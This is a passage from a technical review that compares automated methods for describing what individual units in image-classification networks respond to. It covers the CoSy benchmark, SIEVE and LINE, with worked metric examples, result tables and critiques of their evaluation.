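The main score is the area under the curve (AUC), the share of all pairs of one generated image and one control image in which the generated image activates the unit more. Suppose three generated pictures of lamps have activations of 10, 6 and 2, and four control photographs have 7, 4, 3 and 1. The first lamp picture outranks all four controls, the second outranks three and the third outranks one. The total is 8 of 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A description unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

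Because the AUC depends only on the order of the images, it would stay the same if the first lamp picture had an activation of 1,000. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), takes the size of the response into account:

MAD = (mean of generated images − mean of control images) / standard deviation of control images

In the example, this is (6 − 3.75)/2.5, or 0.9.

Kopf and colleagues checked the benchmark on output units of four ImageNet networks, where each unit stands for a known class. Correct class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The generated images activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

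Generated images of scenes are less realistic, or at least less typical, than generated images of objects. With the best prompts, the average CLIP similarity between generated and real images was 0.72 for ImageNet's objects but 0.64 for Places365's scenes. Part of this gap may reflect how varied real scenes are.

The team then scored three methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of two Places365 networks. On a ResNet-50, INVERT had an AUC of 0.94, CLIP-Dissect 0.92 and MILAN 0.65. On a DenseNet-161, the scores were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.56. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC on real photographs. MILAN was at a disadvantage because some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", give an image generator little to draw. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator can't illustrate it.

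### SIEVE: discarding labels that fail

SIEVE stands for "Select, Hypothesize, Verify", and works on the layer just before a network's output:

1. The program keeps only units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median, and takes the top 20 images for each.
2. It crops each image to the region where the unit is most active and sorts the crops into groups that look alike. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-matching labels from a fixed list.
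3. Stable Diffusion draws images of each label. The program measures the label's activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more than 99% of the probing images do. It discards labels whose rate is below the average.

The grouping lets a polysemantic unit have several labels. The last step can catch mistakes that come from the top images. For one unit of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first had an activation rate of 98% and the second 26%.

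Ji and colleagues tested SIEVE on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the dataset's test photographs as probing images. They also labelled the output units, whose correct names are known, and measured how similar the labels were to those names with two text encoders. WWW, in the last row, is another method that picks labels from a list:

| Method | Activation rate | Similarity to correct names, CLIP | Similarity to correct names, second encoder |
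|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 85.8% | 0.794 | 0.445 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58.3% | 0.776 | 0.446 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 53.1% | 0.746 | 0.442 |
| WWW | 52.2% | 0.762 | 0.459 |

All four rates are far above the 1% expected for a random probing image. Some of SIEVE's large lead comes from the team discarding labels with below-average rates before calculating the reported average. For example, if four labels have rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, their average is 55%, but discarding the last two raises it to 85%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team filtered the other methods' labels the same way. Where the correct names are known, SIEVE performs about as well as the other methods.

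The team measured the effect of each step on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Version of SIEVE | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.3% |
| Without grouping | 81.5% |
| Without selecting units | 77.9% |
| Without verification | 72.9% |
| Without all three | 45.6% |

Verification made the largest difference, about 13 percentage points. Even without it, SIEVE was well ahead of CLIP-Dissect, which scored 57.9% on this network. However, the selection step had already removed units with no clear preference, which are probably the hardest to name. The exact cut-off for selecting units hardly mattered, since values from 4 to 12 all gave rates of about 86%.

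Discarding a doubtful label still makes sense, because a wrong label is worse than none. But an average over the remaining labels doesn't show how many units have no labels left.

The activation rate measures recall on generated images, and a label can have perfect recall and poor precision. If the 365 scene classes are equally common, each makes up 0.27% of the photographs. Suppose every picture of an attic activates a unit above its threshold, and only photographs from the attic class show attics. The top 1% of all photographs pass the threshold, so at least 73% of those show something else.

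The generator also has to produce images like those the network was trained on. On a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, SIEVE's activation rate fell to 75.5% and CLIP-Dissect's to 43.2%. The generated images looked little like aerial views, so some correct labels may have failed the test.

### LINE: from "pool table" to "weightlifting"

SIEVE can reject a bad label, but it can't generate a better one as LINE can. Unusually, LINE doesn't start from a unit's top-activating images. Its language model receives only the names of concepts and their scores.

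The program first measures the unit's activation on 50 real photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It puts the five best class names and five random ones on a scoreboard, then scores all ten with generated images. Ten rounds follow, each with three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, with varied lighting and camera angles.
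3. The unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

Finally, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the top three, and the program scores it the same way. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full record for unit 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The best concepts on the starting scoreboard were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The search then went as follows:

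| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In the third round, the language model classed pool tables, dumbbells and barbells as exercise equipment and proposed "weightlifting", which scored 66% higher than "pool table". ImageNet has no class with this name, so a method restricted to ImageNet classes couldn't have found it.

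The remaining rounds were less useful. Three of the ten proposals were already on the scoreboard, although the instructions required new ones. After round 3, the model mostly reworded the idea of a heavy bar. It never proposed "gym" or "games room", which might have explained why pool tables scored so well. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck on one theme and miss other things a polysemantic unit responds to. The low score for "weighted axis" means little, because the generator failed to draw it properly.

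LINE also chooses the label with the highest score, but the scores are noisy because each is an average over only five pictures. For unit 1364 of the same network, LINE chose "miniskirt", which scored 1.28, over "washbasin", which scored about 1.23. CLIP-Dissect labeled the unit "bathroom", which had an AUC of 0.97 on CoSy, compared with 0.88 for "miniskirt". SIEVE's verification step might well have rejected "miniskirt", because the average activation for miniskirt pictures is below the unit's 99th-percentile activation of 1.57.

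### Scores on generated and natural images

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 units from each of two Places365 networks. They measured the AUC on CoSy, and also the correlation between each unit's activations on real photographs and how well SigLIP thought the label fitted them. The paper prints the correlations in tenths, so its 0.51 for LINE on the ResNet-18 means 0.051:

| Method | AUC, ResNet-18 | AUC, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-18 | Correlation, ResNet-50 |
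|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| INVERT | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

On both networks, LINE has the highest AUC and a statistically significant lead over CLIP-Dissect. An AUC of 0.93 means a control photograph outranks a generated picture of the label only 7% of the time.

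The improvement comes from the loop. Using only the best concept on the starting scoreboard gave an AUC of 0.87 on the ResNet-18 and 0.88 on the ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect. The language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units across all six networks in the study.

However, a better word list might have helped the other methods just as much. Kopf and colleagues had added the names of Places365's scene classes to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary, but Zaigrajew and colleagues left out such additions to standardise the comparison. INVERT chose from ImageNet's class names in the new study. In the earlier one, it had scored 0.94 on a Places365 ResNet-50, the same as LINE's score in the new study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies sampled different units.

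LINE's scores are also circular, because LINE looks for the concept whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and CoSy then rewards concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit. Both use Stable Diffusion XL, so any quirk of that generator that activates a unit can affect both the choice of concept and its score. When LINE used a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell to 0.90 on the ResNet-18 and 0.93 on the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-18, that AUC is only 0.01 higher than CLIP-Dissect's, and LINE's MAD drops below CLIP-Dissect's. Changing the generator removes only part of the circularity, because LINE's search and CoSy's scoring both still rely on generated pictures.

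The correlations avoid this problem because they use real photographs. Describe-and-Dissect has the highest correlation on both Places365 networks. Its lead is about 2.7 standard errors on the ResNet-50 but only 1.6 on the ResNet-18, if the two methods' scores are treated as independent. All the scores are low, which matters more than the differences between them. Even Describe-and-Dissect's typical description accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a unit's activations.

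These correlations are also much lower than those in an earlier study by Oikarinen and Weng, which also used SigLIP. They measured 0.22 for CLIP-Dissect on the last block of a Places365 ResNet-18, more than seven times the figure here. The set-ups must differ in some way, so I'd trust the ranking of the methods more than the size of the scores.

Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that the correlations show LINE's success isn't an artefact of testing with generated images, since LINE comes first or second on every network and first overall. This is a fair answer to the charge that LINE merely exploits the benchmark. But LINE's overall lead over Describe-and-Dissect, 0.047 to 0.041, depends on two vision transformers, where a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code affected the results. On the four ResNets alone, LINE averages 0.056 and Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058.

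AUC and correlation seem to measure different things, since a unit's two scores were only weakly related across the labels LINE found. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that later versions of LINE might do better by searching for a high correlation instead of a high average activation.

### Other things that activate the unit

A high AUC shows that pictures of the named concept are enough to activate the unit, but the unit may also respond to other concepts.

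Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on every lamp and every bus, and 0 on everything else. The control set has 1,000 photographs, of which 20 show lamps and 20 show buses. Each generated picture of a lamp outranks the 960 photographs that show neither, so "lamp" has an AUC of 0.96. "Bus" and "desk lamp" also score 0.96, though each of the three labels omits at least half of what activates the unit. "Furniture" would score much lower if many of the generated pictures had no lamp in them. The test therefore penalises labels that are too broad, but not labels that are too narrow.

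Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in their tests with altered labels. Adding wrong labels lowered the AUC, calculated as in CoSy, for almost every unit, but removing half of the correct labels lowered it for only 53% of units. For MAD, the figures were 99% and 60%.

They trace the problem to the control images. CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, even one that plainly shows a lamp. A score that ignores missing labels suits such incomplete data, but for the same reason it can't detect a description that is too narrow.

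A label can pass this test even if the concept alone doesn't activate the unit. A generator asked for "weightlifting" will probably also draw a gym, with mirrors, racks and people, so the label would pass if the unit responded only to the mirrors. Real scene photographs have the same problem, and image generators learn from such photographs.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images with another test. Generated images can measure how often the concept activates the unit, and people looking at the unit's top images can judge how often an active image shows the concept. The F1-score combines the two results. If 98% of the generated images activate a unit but only half of its top images fit the label, the F1-score is 0.66, so a narrow label that looks nearly perfect on generated images alone gets a much lower score. Another option is to have a model check every image, including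 the controls, for the concept.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried joining LINE's three highest-scoring concepts with "and". This raised the correlation to 0.073 on the Places365 ResNet-18 and 0.065 on the ResNet-50, above Describe-and-Dissect on both, and raised the AUC to 0.96 on both. They kept the single label as their main result because the combined descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

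### Removing the object from a photograph

Generating a picture that contains the concept tests whether its presence activates the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried the reverse on units of the Places365 ResNet-50. They took validation photographs that strongly activated a unit and prompted an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the object named in the label.

Removing a volcano from a photograph reduced one unit's activation to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. Because most of the photograph stays the same, this is stronger evidence that the unit was responding to the named object than a test with a generated picture. It still can't rule out that the unit responds to other objects in other photographs.

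The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture. For one unit, activation rose after one of the six edits. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered activations by itself. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photographs would help separate the effect of removing the labeled object from the effect of editing the image.
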